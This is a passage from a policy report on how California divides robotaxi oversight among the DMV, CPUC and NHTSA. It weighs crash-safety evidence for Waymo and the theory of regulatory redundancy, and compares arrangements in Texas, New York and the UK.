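| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–24 | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (about 79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (about 85–99%) |

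The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate. They are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 183 with any injury and three with a serious injury or death) and don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Insurance claims also show an advantage, and they do not depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

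The IIHS study is the most independent of these, but it relies on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. Two of its authors had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Jang found that companies' descriptions often leave things out. Where the federal form named a police agency, at least 46% of the descriptions did not mention the police. IIHS may therefore have excluded some crashes that should have counted because their descriptions made them look too minor, although it counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, whatever the description said.

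None of this seems likely to explain a difference of two-thirds or more. The police, insurance and airbag data have different weaknesses, and Waymo does much better than human drivers in all three. On surface streets in these cities, its cars are very probably safer per mile than the average human driver.

### What the crash studies leave out

Both comparisons exclude freeways. IIHS studied a period when Waymo's driverless cars did not use them, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. The 95% reduction Waymo advertises is therefore not evidence about the roads the DMV banned its cars from.

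There is also too little evidence on deaths. In the areas IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so 50 million miles without one would not be surprising even at the average human rate. Waymo has since driven much farther but still considers its mileage too low to publish a separate figure for fatal crashes.

Results for cyclists are similarly uncertain. IIHS found only three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, which is more reassuring, but no outside group has repeated the analysis at that scale.

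Empty robotaxis make the injury figures look better because nobody is inside to be hurt. Jang, whose paper lists no employer, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which accounted for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its cars are in 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deploys. That is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain the whole advantage.

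There is much less evidence on robotaxi companies other than Waymo. Jang was able to include them by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car ahead. That suggests the software is good at not hitting the car ahead, but Waymo's cars account for most of the data, and the method cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

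### Failures that leave no crash report

These studies include a robotaxi that stops in the road only if something collides with it. Whether any other official record includes it depends on how the stop ends.

| What the robotaxi does | NHTSA crash report | DMV report | CPUC report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits ten minutes in a lane for a remote assistant, then drives on | No | Not as an immobilization | Yes, as a stoppage |
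| Stays in the lane until a person drives it away | No | Yes, as an immobilization | Yes, as a stoppage |
| Enters a closed lane and hits nothing | No | Only if police write a notice | Only after a citation or complaint |

The DMV's definition of an immobilization would have missed most of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the blackout. About 60 ended with a person moving the car, so the DMV might have received about that many reports. Each would have noted whether several Waymo cars were stuck at once, but the DMV would have had no measure of the queue for remote help that caused the trouble.

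The CPUC's category, by contrast, probably includes some harmless pauses. Waymo told the CPUC that without an expert's review of each stop, no one can always be sure the car needed the help it received. The DMV's immobilization reports are more useful because they cover how long the car stood there and what it blocked. If companies had to report the same details for every stop of two minutes or more, both agencies could tell a pause at the kerb from a stop that blocked a fire engine.

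Robotaxis entering roadworks are the least well recorded type of incident. The public knows about the 24 incidents of 2026 mainly because Waymo listed them in its recall filings. A company files a recall only after it decides there is a defect, so the filings cannot serve as a regular count of incidents. Without Waymo's freeway mileage, there is also no public incident rate to support or challenge the DMV's ban.

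### Can the records show whether divided authority matters?

No existing dataset isolates the effect of dividing authority among several agencies. Comparing California with other states will not isolate it either, because the streets differ too much. Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, but the human crash rate it uses as a benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

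One state's action can also change how robotaxis operate in other states. Waymo, for example, responded to the DMV's ban by stopping freeway trips everywhere. A comparison of freeway incidents across states would then show little difference, even if the DMV's order had prevented many incidents.

A better study would follow several companies through a change of regulator and compare them with similar fleets whose regulators stayed the same. It would measure the time from the first incident of each failure to a correction that worked, and how often the failure recurred per million miles on the same type of road. Companies in every state would have to report their mileage and any failures that did not cause a collision, using the same definitions. The study would also need more than one large operator, which California does not have.

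## Do several regulators catch more failures than one?

Several regulators catch more failures than one if they check the same thing, draw on different evidence and each work as hard as they would alone. California's robotaxi regulators seldom meet all three conditions, because they mostly check different things and get much of their information about a failure from the company whose car failed.

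### Redundancy and division of labour

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which reformers of public administration had long treated as waste, could make government reliable in much the same way that redundancy makes an airliner reliable. The paper opens with an emergency landing, in which the pilot of Landau's plane landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to make up for a rudder problem. Landau called the airliner "a very redundant system."

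The argument rests on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that one can build a reliable system from unreliable parts by adding enough spares. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes Landau as explaining that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy grows, so a few extra parts can make a system much more reliable. Landau conceded that a nearly fail-safe system might still cost too much.

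The same post contrasts this with a production line of 100 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time. The whole line succeeds only 36.6% of the time, because no step can make up for a mistake in another.

Two regulators provide redundancy when they check the same thing, because one can catch what the other missed. If they divide the work, each checks something different, so the state has only one chance to catch each fault, however many agencies take part. Dividing the work can still be sensible, since specialists may make fewer mistakes and no agency repeats another's work.

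### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's driving software has a serious fault, and any reviewer who finds it can keep the cars off the road. A careful reviewer misses the fault with probability 0.3.

| Who reviews the software | Calculation | Chance that the fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three careful reviewers, working independently | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.027 |
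| The same three, with a 0.1 chance that the company's data mislead them all | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.027) | 0.124 |
| Three relaxed reviewers, who each miss the fault with probability 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.343 |

Three independent reviewers miss the fault about one-eleventh as often as one does. Misleading data remove much of this gain, although three reviewers still do far better than one, who would miss the fault with probability 0.37 if the data were equally unreliable. Adding reviewers would then hardly help, and even a hundred could not bring the probability of a miss below 0.1, because all of them would be reading the same bad data. Halving the chance of misleading data would lower that probability to about 0.076 with the original three. A state in this position should look for better evidence before it creates another agency.

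Three relaxed reviewers can do worse as a group than one careful reviewer, but only if each of the three misses the fault more than about two-thirds of the time.

Extra reviewers can also block a safe service. If three reviewers must all approve it and each independently refuses with probability 0.1, they block it with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.271, compared with 0.1 for a single reviewer. If the cars are safer than human drivers, as Waymo's very probably are on surface streets, a wrongful refusal leads to more injuries as well as costing money.

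The state could instead decide by a majority vote of the three reviewers. The probability of wrongly blocking a safe service would then be only 0.028, but the probability of letting the fault through would be 0.216. The choice of voting rule depends on which mistake the state considers worse.

Now suppose each of the three reviewers examines a different part of the service, and each part has a fault. The chance that at least one fault gets through is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 0.657. The company still needs all three approvals, so the chance of a wrongful refusal remains 0.271.

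### How an added safeguard can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards that their designers counted as independent. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and fluid, and engineers thought it could not lose all three. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the hydraulic lines of all three. Each guard a nuclear site hires adds some protection but also a possible way in for attackers, because the guard may be working for them.

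Social shirking occurs when people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. Overcompensation occurs when people feel so well protected that they take greater risks, like a driver who follows the car ahead more closely after buying better brakes.

The evidence for these effects is suggestive. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism follows from its assumptions, but not how often it occurs at real sites. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other possible harms, such as damage to guards' morale, and cited interviews suggesting that some plants had experienced them. But Bunn pointed out that such arguments show only that the number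 of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant much safer, and more regulators might do the same for robotaxis.

### Why an agency might relax

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show when agencies will leave work to one another. In the model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and each agency then chooses its policy or how much effort to put in.

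With the invented numbers above, an agency that is the software's only reviewer can cut the chance of a miss from 0.7 to 0.3 by working carefully. Suppose the agency considers careful work worth the staff time and political trouble only if it lowers that chance by more than 0.3. It will then do the work, because the reduction is 0.4.

Now suppose two other agencies also review the software. Even if both are relaxed, they will catch the fault about half the time, so careful work by the first agency reduces the overall chance of a miss by only 0.196. If both are careful, the reduction is just 0.036. Either way, careful work is no longer worth the effort. Since all three agencies face the same choice, all three relax, even if none is lazy or indifferent to safety, and the fault gets through with probability 0.343.

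Ting found that redundancy can help when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's. If even one agency wants nearly the same thing as the politician, redundancy helps less, and several agencies can do worse than one. The politician may also not need a second agency if the first knows it could lose the task altogether.

For robotaxis, this makes free-riding a more serious worry if the agencies sincerely care about safety. It also suggests that holding each agency accountable for its own review, whatever the others find, would help. An agency that has to publish its reasons cannot rely as easily on another agency's work.

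### Problems that no agency takes up

According to Gersen (2011) in *Designing Agencies*, a legislature dividing a field chooses whether to give a matter to one agency or several, and whether to assign the whole field or only part of it. These choices can produce either overlap or a gap, which Gersen calls "underlap". The law is often so unclear that nobody knows whether authority belongs to two agencies, one or none.

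Gersen suggests that a legislature might use this uncertainty on purpose. If agencies want more authority, and the legislature gives it to whichever develops the most expertise, they may compete to deal with problems on the border between them. But agencies do not always want more authority. The US Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency may prefer to avoid a controversial subject, especially if regulating it would cause conflict with another agency.

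The legal scholar William Buzbee explained in 2003 how a regulatory gap can persist even when several bodies could act. He called this the "regulatory commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because nobody has enough reason to look after it. Such gaps arise when a problem, such as urban sprawl, does not match the territory or powers of any single regulator. The first body to act must pay for the research and face the lawsuits and political opposition, while the others share the benefits. If nobody acts, voters cannot easily tell whom to blame, and campaigners do not know where to take their demands.

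The agencies in Ting's model all have the same task, though they may do it badly. In Buzbee's commons, each body can say that the task belongs to another, so more staff would do little to help unless the legislature also made one body responsible.

When local governments try to fill such a gap, state or federal law sometimes blocks them. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021) examines three Hawai‘i counties that passed ordinances on genetically engineered seed crops. Federal courts struck down the ordinances, finding that state law implicitly displaced them, even though state and federal regulation of the crops had significant gaps. California's cities face a similar obstacle with robotaxis.

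### What California has

The DMV and the CPUC mostly divide the work of approving a robotaxi service in California. The DMV reviews the driving, and the CPUC reviews only the care of passengers. The CPUC's approval can therefore delay or stop a safe service, which is one of the main drawbacks of redundancy, while giving little protection against a mistake by the DMV. It does add a check on passenger safety that the DMV would not otherwise make.

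NHTSA and the DMV overlap more after a car fails, because both can respond to dangerous driving software. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) make a similar distinction for environmental law in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, arguing that the case for overlap depends on what the agencies are doing. For example, it might be useful for two agencies to enforce a rule even if only one should write it. NHTSA and the DMV overlap only partly even in enforcement, because only NHTSA can act nationwide and only the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit.

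This arrangement grew out of older rules for vehicles, drivers and limousines, and nobody designed it as a system of backups. Overlap elsewhere often has political origins. Gersen notes that it can result from compromises between interest groups that favour different agencies. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) traces it to how Congress divides its work among committees. The number of agencies is therefore poor evidence that anyone intended them to back each other up.

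California's record includes an example of nearly every mechanism.

| Case | What happened | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai's crash, 2021 | The DMV kept the driverless cars off the road while NHTSA looked into the code | Division of labour |
| Cruise's crash, 2023 | The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, but all of them depended on Cruise's video | Redundancy, weakened by shared evidence |
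| Stops in traffic lanes before 2026 | The DMV could have required reports from deployed fleets but did not | A gap |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Waymo's extra check at dark traffic lights overwhelmed its remote staff | A safeguard that backfired |
| San Diego's trolley warning, 2026 | No state body had to answer it | The regulatory commons |
| Freeway roadworks, 2026 | The DMV banned the cars after Waymo's recall had failed to solve the problem | Redundancy, but only after the problem returned |
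| Tesla's chauffeured rides | A Level 2 classification, which Tesla makes first, keeps the service out of both state programmes | Common-mode error, if the classification is wrong |

The Cruise and freeway cases give some support to Landau's argument. In each, a second agency helped because it had better information or a stronger power than the first. The figure of 0.027 would apply if two agencies independently tested the same software, but neither case shows this.

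There is much less evidence that any agency relaxed because another was watching. Neither NHTSA nor the DMV is known to have tested Waymo's freeway correction before the cars returned to freeways in the summer of 2026. Free-riding could explain that, but so could a shortage of engineers or trust in Waymo. Only the agencies' internal records could show whether one held back because it was counting on the other. The CPUC defers to the DMV on driving under a stated policy, so it would be unfair to call that "shirking".

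These cases became public because something went wrong. The public may never hear about a company that improves its passenger plan before applying because it expects a CPUC review, or that fixes a fault early because of a call from NHTSA. The record could therefore understate the value of having several regulators. It could equally omit faults that every agency missed and that have not yet hurt anyone.

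### The case for a single expert regulator

A single regulator could put the engineers who understand driving software in one office and give them all the data. California now splits the data between agencies. For example, the CPUC has the fuller record of stopped cars, but the DMV decides whether a fleet should shrink. A single office could compare the stops with the company's safety case without waiting for another agency to mention a pattern.

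A single regulator would also be easier to hold to account because, as Gersen explains, citizens would know where to complain and legislators would know whom to blame. San Diego's transit agency would have had one place to send its warning about the trolleys, and that regulator could not have replied that stalled cars were another agency's responsibility.

The usual objection to giving one agency several missions is that it will neglect some of them. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the federal government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed offshore safety. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine this kind of reform and finds that competing missions harm an agency's performance, but that keeping them together can still be better if the tasks need coordination. Robotaxi regulation probably needs coordination because, when a car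 stops in a dangerous place with a passenger inside, the best response depends on both what the software can do and what the passenger should do.

But a single regulator would be easier for the industry to capture, meaning that it might come to serve the companies it oversees. An interest group must spend more to win over several agencies than one. The risk is unusually high in California because Waymo provides almost all robotaxi service there. A specialist robotaxi agency would deal mainly with Waymo, depend on it for information and probably hire some of the same engineers as Waymo. Two agencies give less protection than they seem to if both rely on Waymo's data, but the company would still have to persuade two sets of officials.

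If a single agency regulated robotaxis and its staff misjudged the software, no other state body would have the authority to stop the cars. The agency could also miss important evidence, as the DMV did until another agency told it about the dragging.

Correction could be slow as well, because an organisation with nothing to compare itself with may not realise that it has made a mistake. Acquisition Talk gives the example of American military rocket launches, which cost the Defense Department more than $400 million each on average. It was not clear that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX built its own rocket. An agency that approved a driving system also has to admit its own error to withdraw the approval. An agency that took no part in the approval can look at the same evidence without that embarrassment.

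Merging agencies would not end shared authority. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that consolidation does not solve the problems that overlapping and fragmented powers create. California could combine the robotaxi work of the DMV and the CPUC, but it could not absorb NHTSA. City fire crews would also still be among the first to find stalled cars blocking their way, so the combined agency would still need a reliable way to get their reports.

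## How else could the authority be divided?

Texas, New York and the United Kingdom each divide authority over robotaxis differently from California. Texas keeps authority at the state level and bars cities from regulating the cars. In New York City, a company needs permission from both the state and the city even to test robotaxis. In the UK, a national agency grants the permits, but for taxi-like services it first needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL).

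| | Texas | New York City | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | The Texas DMV, since May 2026 | The state and the city, for testing | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with TfL's consent |
| Who can stop the cars? | The Texas DMV | The state or the city, by refusing a permit | The DVSA |
| Who hears local complaints? | The city, which cannot act on them, and the Texas DMV | The city | TfL before the permit, the DVSA afterwards |
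| What has happened? | Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin | No robotaxi service | Rides with a driver at the wheel |

### Texas: one state authority

Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, but for years the state issued no robotaxi permits. A company could run driverless cars if they were registered, insured and able to obey traffic law. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required companies since 28 May 2026 to hold authorisation from the Texas DMV to run a commercial driverless service. Companies get this authorisation largely by certifying their own compliance, and the department can suspend or revoke it if the cars endanger the public.

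When Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in Austin at the start of the 2025–26 school year, Texas therefore had no permit to suspend. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo that cameras on its buses had recorded 19 violations since August. Five came in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but the company kept them running. By late January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations.

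Austin could still issue tickets. According to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026), most of Waymo's tickets there were for the same parking habit, which suggests that fines alone do not quickly change how a fleet behaves.

That left the federal agencies. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo issued a recall that December.

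Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that when NHTSA opened its recall query a year later, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo's November 2025 software update. The agency has not published the total, but about 14 of the school district's first 19 cases happened before November 2025. If NHTSA counted those, roughly 15 or more incidents must have followed the update for them to be the majority.

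The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened a separate inquiry in January 2026. It found that in one case that month, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. New driving software would not necessarily prevent that mistake.

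Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. This is encouraging, although schools were closed for much of the summer.

California might not have done much better in the autumn of 2025, when its DMV could only suspend Waymo's permit or negotiate. Since April 2026, the agency has been able to restrict a fleet's hours, which is close to what the Austin district wanted. The Texas DMV now has powers of its own, but there is no public sign that it has used them in response to the school bus problem. The lack of a permit to withdraw contributed more to Austin's trouble than having only one regulator did.

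### New York: two permissions

Companies that want to test autonomous vehicles in New York City would need approval from both the city and the state, according to a spokesman for the city's transport department quoted in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). In 2025 the city gave Waymo a six-month testing permit. To carry passengers for pay, Waymo would also need licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission and a change in state law. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited robotaxi service outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal the next month.

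Popa (2026) reports in *New York City has defeated Waymo, and the taxi lobby is the reason* that by June, opposition from the mayor, the taxi industry and unions was keeping Waymo's service out of New York City. Waymo was then operating in ten other American cities. In September, a Waymo-backed group began campaigning in Albany on traffic safety grounds. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that the group's supporters included a former head of the state's DMV.

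Neither government in New York has had to supervise a driverless fleet, so the absence of stalled robotaxis there does not show that requiring permission from both produces better oversight. The arrangement also makes it hard to separate safety from the protection of taxi drivers' jobs, since an opponent needs to persuade only one government. If Waymo's safety record elsewhere would hold in New York, the refusal probably leads to some avoidable injuries.

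The double check also doesn't cover every car that steers itself. In September 2026 Tesla's Cybercabs appeared on the city's streets with steering wheels and people in the driver's seats. Tesla had not told the city's transport department, which said that the company was testing a "supervised" system and needed no permit. New York has the same gap as California. A company can avoid both governments' vetoes if its system counts as driver assistance.

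### The United Kingdom: national permits with local consent

The UK divides the work by subject. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new vehicles, judges whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides whether to give a company a permit to carry passengers in it. Local authorities consider how the service would affect their area. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created the permit system, which opened to applications for pilot services on 15 May 2026. The government plans to bring the rest of the act into force in the second half of 2027.

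The DVSA cannot grant a permit for a service resembling a taxi or a minicab (a private hire vehicle, in British law) unless every taxi licensing authority in the area consents. Each has six weeks to answer. If it does not reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The CPUC's fastest review of a Waymo expansion also took six weeks.

The act does not list the grounds on which an authority may refuse. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), suggests that authorities consider matters such as local transport plans, the number of vehicles, pickup points and what the cars do between trips. Authorities do not have to assess the driving. They can answer only yes or no to the formal request, so they must negotiate any changes beforehand. If the company later wants to add vehicles, it needs their consent again.

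This lets TfL keep a robotaxi service out or stop one from growing, and no California city can do either. The DVSA must also consult traffic authorities and emergency services that a permit is likely to affect substantially, even when they have no right to refuse.

*Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the Department for Transport, explains why TfL was not allowed to issue the permits itself. Existing taxi licences do not suit driverless cars, and the government wanted consistent safety standards and expertise across the country. The case against city-by-city regulation in California is similar, but the British government took it as a reason not to let cities run the system, rather than a reason to deny them any say.

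Local authorities have little say once a permit is granted. The DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw it without their consent, and in urgent cases can act first and hear objections later. The government kept its plan even though one council complained that an authority might need to stop a service urgently but "lacks this power", according to the Department for Transport's *Government response* to its consultation.

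The British grounds for suspension are nevertheless better suited than California's to a blackout like San Francisco's. They include serious or repeated disruption to traffic and unacceptable delay to an emergency worker, and neither requires proof that anyone was hurt.

Local authorities also wanted routine data on journeys and vehicle movements. Permits may require companies to share information, but the act makes it a crime for the recipient to pass it on without legal authority. The proposed regulations listed six situations where disclosure would be lawful, such as publishing factual information about safety incidents in the public interest. If a permit does not require the company to send data directly to the city, the city may struggle to get it from the DVSA.

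### London's first service

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first service on 3 September 2026, using cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary minicabs rather than the new permits. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible for the journey. No company had by then completed even the first stage of a driverless permit in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). The London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, said TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

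The route resembles the one Tesla took in California but allows more local control. TfL licensed the Wayve cars and limited their number, while California's cities could do neither for Tesla's cars.

Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, attributes the delay to disputes inside TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. TfL had also not published its guidance on consent by October, which left companies unsure what they had to show. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has said that consent would depend on whether a service supports his transport strategy (OnLondon, *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*). The strategy favours walking, cycling and public transport, so a company whose robotaxis drive safely might still be refused consent. The trade association techUK had wanted authorities to be required to consider government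 guidance when deciding whether to consent.

London's politicians, by contrast, want more power. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee called for the permit power to move to TfL. The committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and cap fleets under the 2027 rules, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*. In June the government had no plans to change the roles. One gap concerns cars that carry no passengers. In *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis as rollout looms*, TfL's head warned that companies could seek to run deliveries without TfL's approval.

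London is also unusually well suited to local consent because one body licenses taxis for the whole city. In Greater Manchester, ten councils license taxis, and a service covering the whole area would need all ten to agree. The government does not expect the pilot services to cross boundaries between licensing areas. A California version of the British system would have to give the decision to a regional body, or Waymo's Los Angeles service would again depend on the consent of every small city in its service area.

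### What federal law reserves to NHTSA

Texas and New York can differ so much because NHTSA has no standard for how driving software behaves. Under the Safety Act, once NHTSA has a standard in effect for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for the same aspect must be identical. Without a federal standard, states can decide for themselves whether the software is fit to drive.

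Only NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from a federal standard. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need such an exemption, and a state permit cannot replace it. Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026. NHTSA then began investigating Tesla over the Cybercabs Tesla had deployed in Austin without going through the exemption process, according to *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

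Meeting a federal standard does not automatically protect a company from lawsuits. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal decision to let carmakers choose among safety devices. A federal standard can therefore displace more state law than its wording suggests.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing such standards for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA adopted one on construction zones, for example, California might have to give up any different performance standard of its own, even if Congress passed no law. A court would probably have to decide whether an order like the DMV's freeway ban counts as a "standard."

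### What the bills in Congress would change

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in February 2026, would stop states and cities from regulating the performance of automated driving systems. A 2017 bill of the same name would have done this too, but it passed only the House. The new bill would require companies to prepare a safety case. It would also let a manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year under an exemption, up from 2,500.

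States would keep their traditional powers, such as registration, insurance and traffic law. These powers would be hard to separate from regulation of the vehicle, because the driving software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. The DMV's freeway ban looks like traffic law because it controls where cars may go, but the DMV imposed it because of how the software performed. Waymo could therefore argue that the ban regulates performance. The DMV's review of safety cases would be even harder to defend, because it is plainly about performance.

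Such provisions might become law as part of the surface transportation bill, which renews federal funding for roads and transit and which Congress has a strong reason to pass. The House version, the BUILD America 250 Act, dates from May 2026 and would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (2026). It came from the House transportation committee, but a different committee handles car safety, so the robotaxi provisions would probably have to be added later.

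A third bill would add a federal duty instead of removing state powers. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July. It would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026). San Francisco's leaders support it. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city was by then also dealing with complaints about traffic jams on 4 July.

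None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Robotaxi companies argue that they cannot design one driving system for fifty sets of performance rules, and that conflicts between the rules will delay a technology that saves lives. The argument is strongest for long-distance trucks, which cross state lines every day. Even so, the public and some state legislators are wary of autonomous trucks, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). The argument is weaker for robotaxis, which stay within mapped areas. Waymo was operating in 13 areas by November 2026 despite the differences between states, although a state can still shut it out, as New York has.

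States reply that they have always decided who is fit to drive on their roads. Safety groups such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety object mainly that if Congress displaces state rules before NHTSA has written its own, nobody will set a performance standard in the meantime. Trial lawyers want to protect the right to sue. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, accuses them of obstructing safer cars because they profit from crashes. They do have a financial interest, but lawsuits can uncover evidence that a company has not given to regulators.

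California's experience supports the safety groups on timing. In November 2026 only the DMV could order Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. If a law had moved responsibility for performance to NHTSA without giving it a similar power, no regulator would have been able to issue that order. A national regulator with that power, however, could have protected road crews in Phoenix as well as in California. The strongest case for preemption therefore depends on strengthening NHTSA first.

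### Coordination without a merger

The agencies can work together better even if authority stays divided. In their 2012 article on shared regulatory space, Freeman and Rossi discuss duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint rules and the use of a lead agency. California's record suggests three more tools.

| Tool | California failure it addresses | Main cost | Has California tried it? |
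|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The CPUC approved Waymo's 2026 expansion without considering how the blackout bore on its driving | Delay, possibly for a routine answer | Informally |
| Agreement between agencies | The DMV waited ten days longer than NHTSA for Cruise's full video | Staff time; weak enforcement | The agencies cited none in the Cruise case |
| Joint rules | The DMV and the CPUC count stopped cars differently | Slow to write and change | No, though the DMV now uses the federal crash form |
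| Lead agency | No state body had to deal with San Diego's trolley warning | Heavy dependence on one agency | Only in part; the CPUC defers to the DMV on driving |
| Shared incident reports | Cruise gave different agencies different accounts | Loss of confidentiality; more data to read | In part |
| Automatic triggers | Waymo decided when its cars returned to freeways in June 2026 | Companies may delay recalls | For suspensions, but not for restrictions |
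| Right to a reasoned reply | No state body had to answer San Diego's trolley warning | Some weeks of delay and staff work | No |

#### Consultation

Freeman and Rossi distinguish weak duties to consult from strong ones. A weak duty only requires an agency to ask for another's views, while stronger ones require it to respond to those views publicly or even obtain the other agency's agreement. A duty between these extremes would suit California. Before approving an expansion, the CPUC could ask the DMV whether anything since the DMV's own approval had changed its view of the vehicles' driving, and publish the reply.

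In 2026 that would have brought the blackout before the responsible agency, the DMV. The DMV might well have answered that nothing had changed, but it would have had to look at 1,593 long stops first, and San Diego's transit agency could have read its answer. A duty to consult that didn't require a public reply would probably do little more than add a letter to the file.

#### Agreements between agencies

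Agencies can make written agreements about how to divide work or exchange information. Freeman and Rossi found that such agreements are common, but courts usually cannot enforce them and agencies seldom check whether they work. The agreements are better suited to simple tasks than to vague promises of cooperation.

One simple task under the agreement would be to forward any video of a serious crash within a day, which would have brought Cruise's full video to the DMV about nine days sooner. The agreement would have to protect trade secrets and passengers' privacy but would require few resources.

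#### Joint rules

Two agencies can also write one set of rules. In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency and NHTSA jointly issued greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for cars so that manufacturers could design one fleet to meet both.

California needs a much smaller change, which the DMV and the CPUC could make by adopting one definition of a stopped robotaxi and one form for reporting it. Joint rules on driving would be a mistake, because both agencies would have to agree each time the technology changed, and the CPUC has less expertise in this area.

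#### A lead agency

A lead agency could run the process while other agencies keep making their own decisions. The DVSA plays much of this role in the UK. It takes the application, asks for local consent, consults the emergency services and monitors the service afterwards. In California, the DMV could do the same for the CPUC, cities and transit agencies. That would give people one place to send complaints and partly address the legislature's finding that no agency weighs all the public interests.

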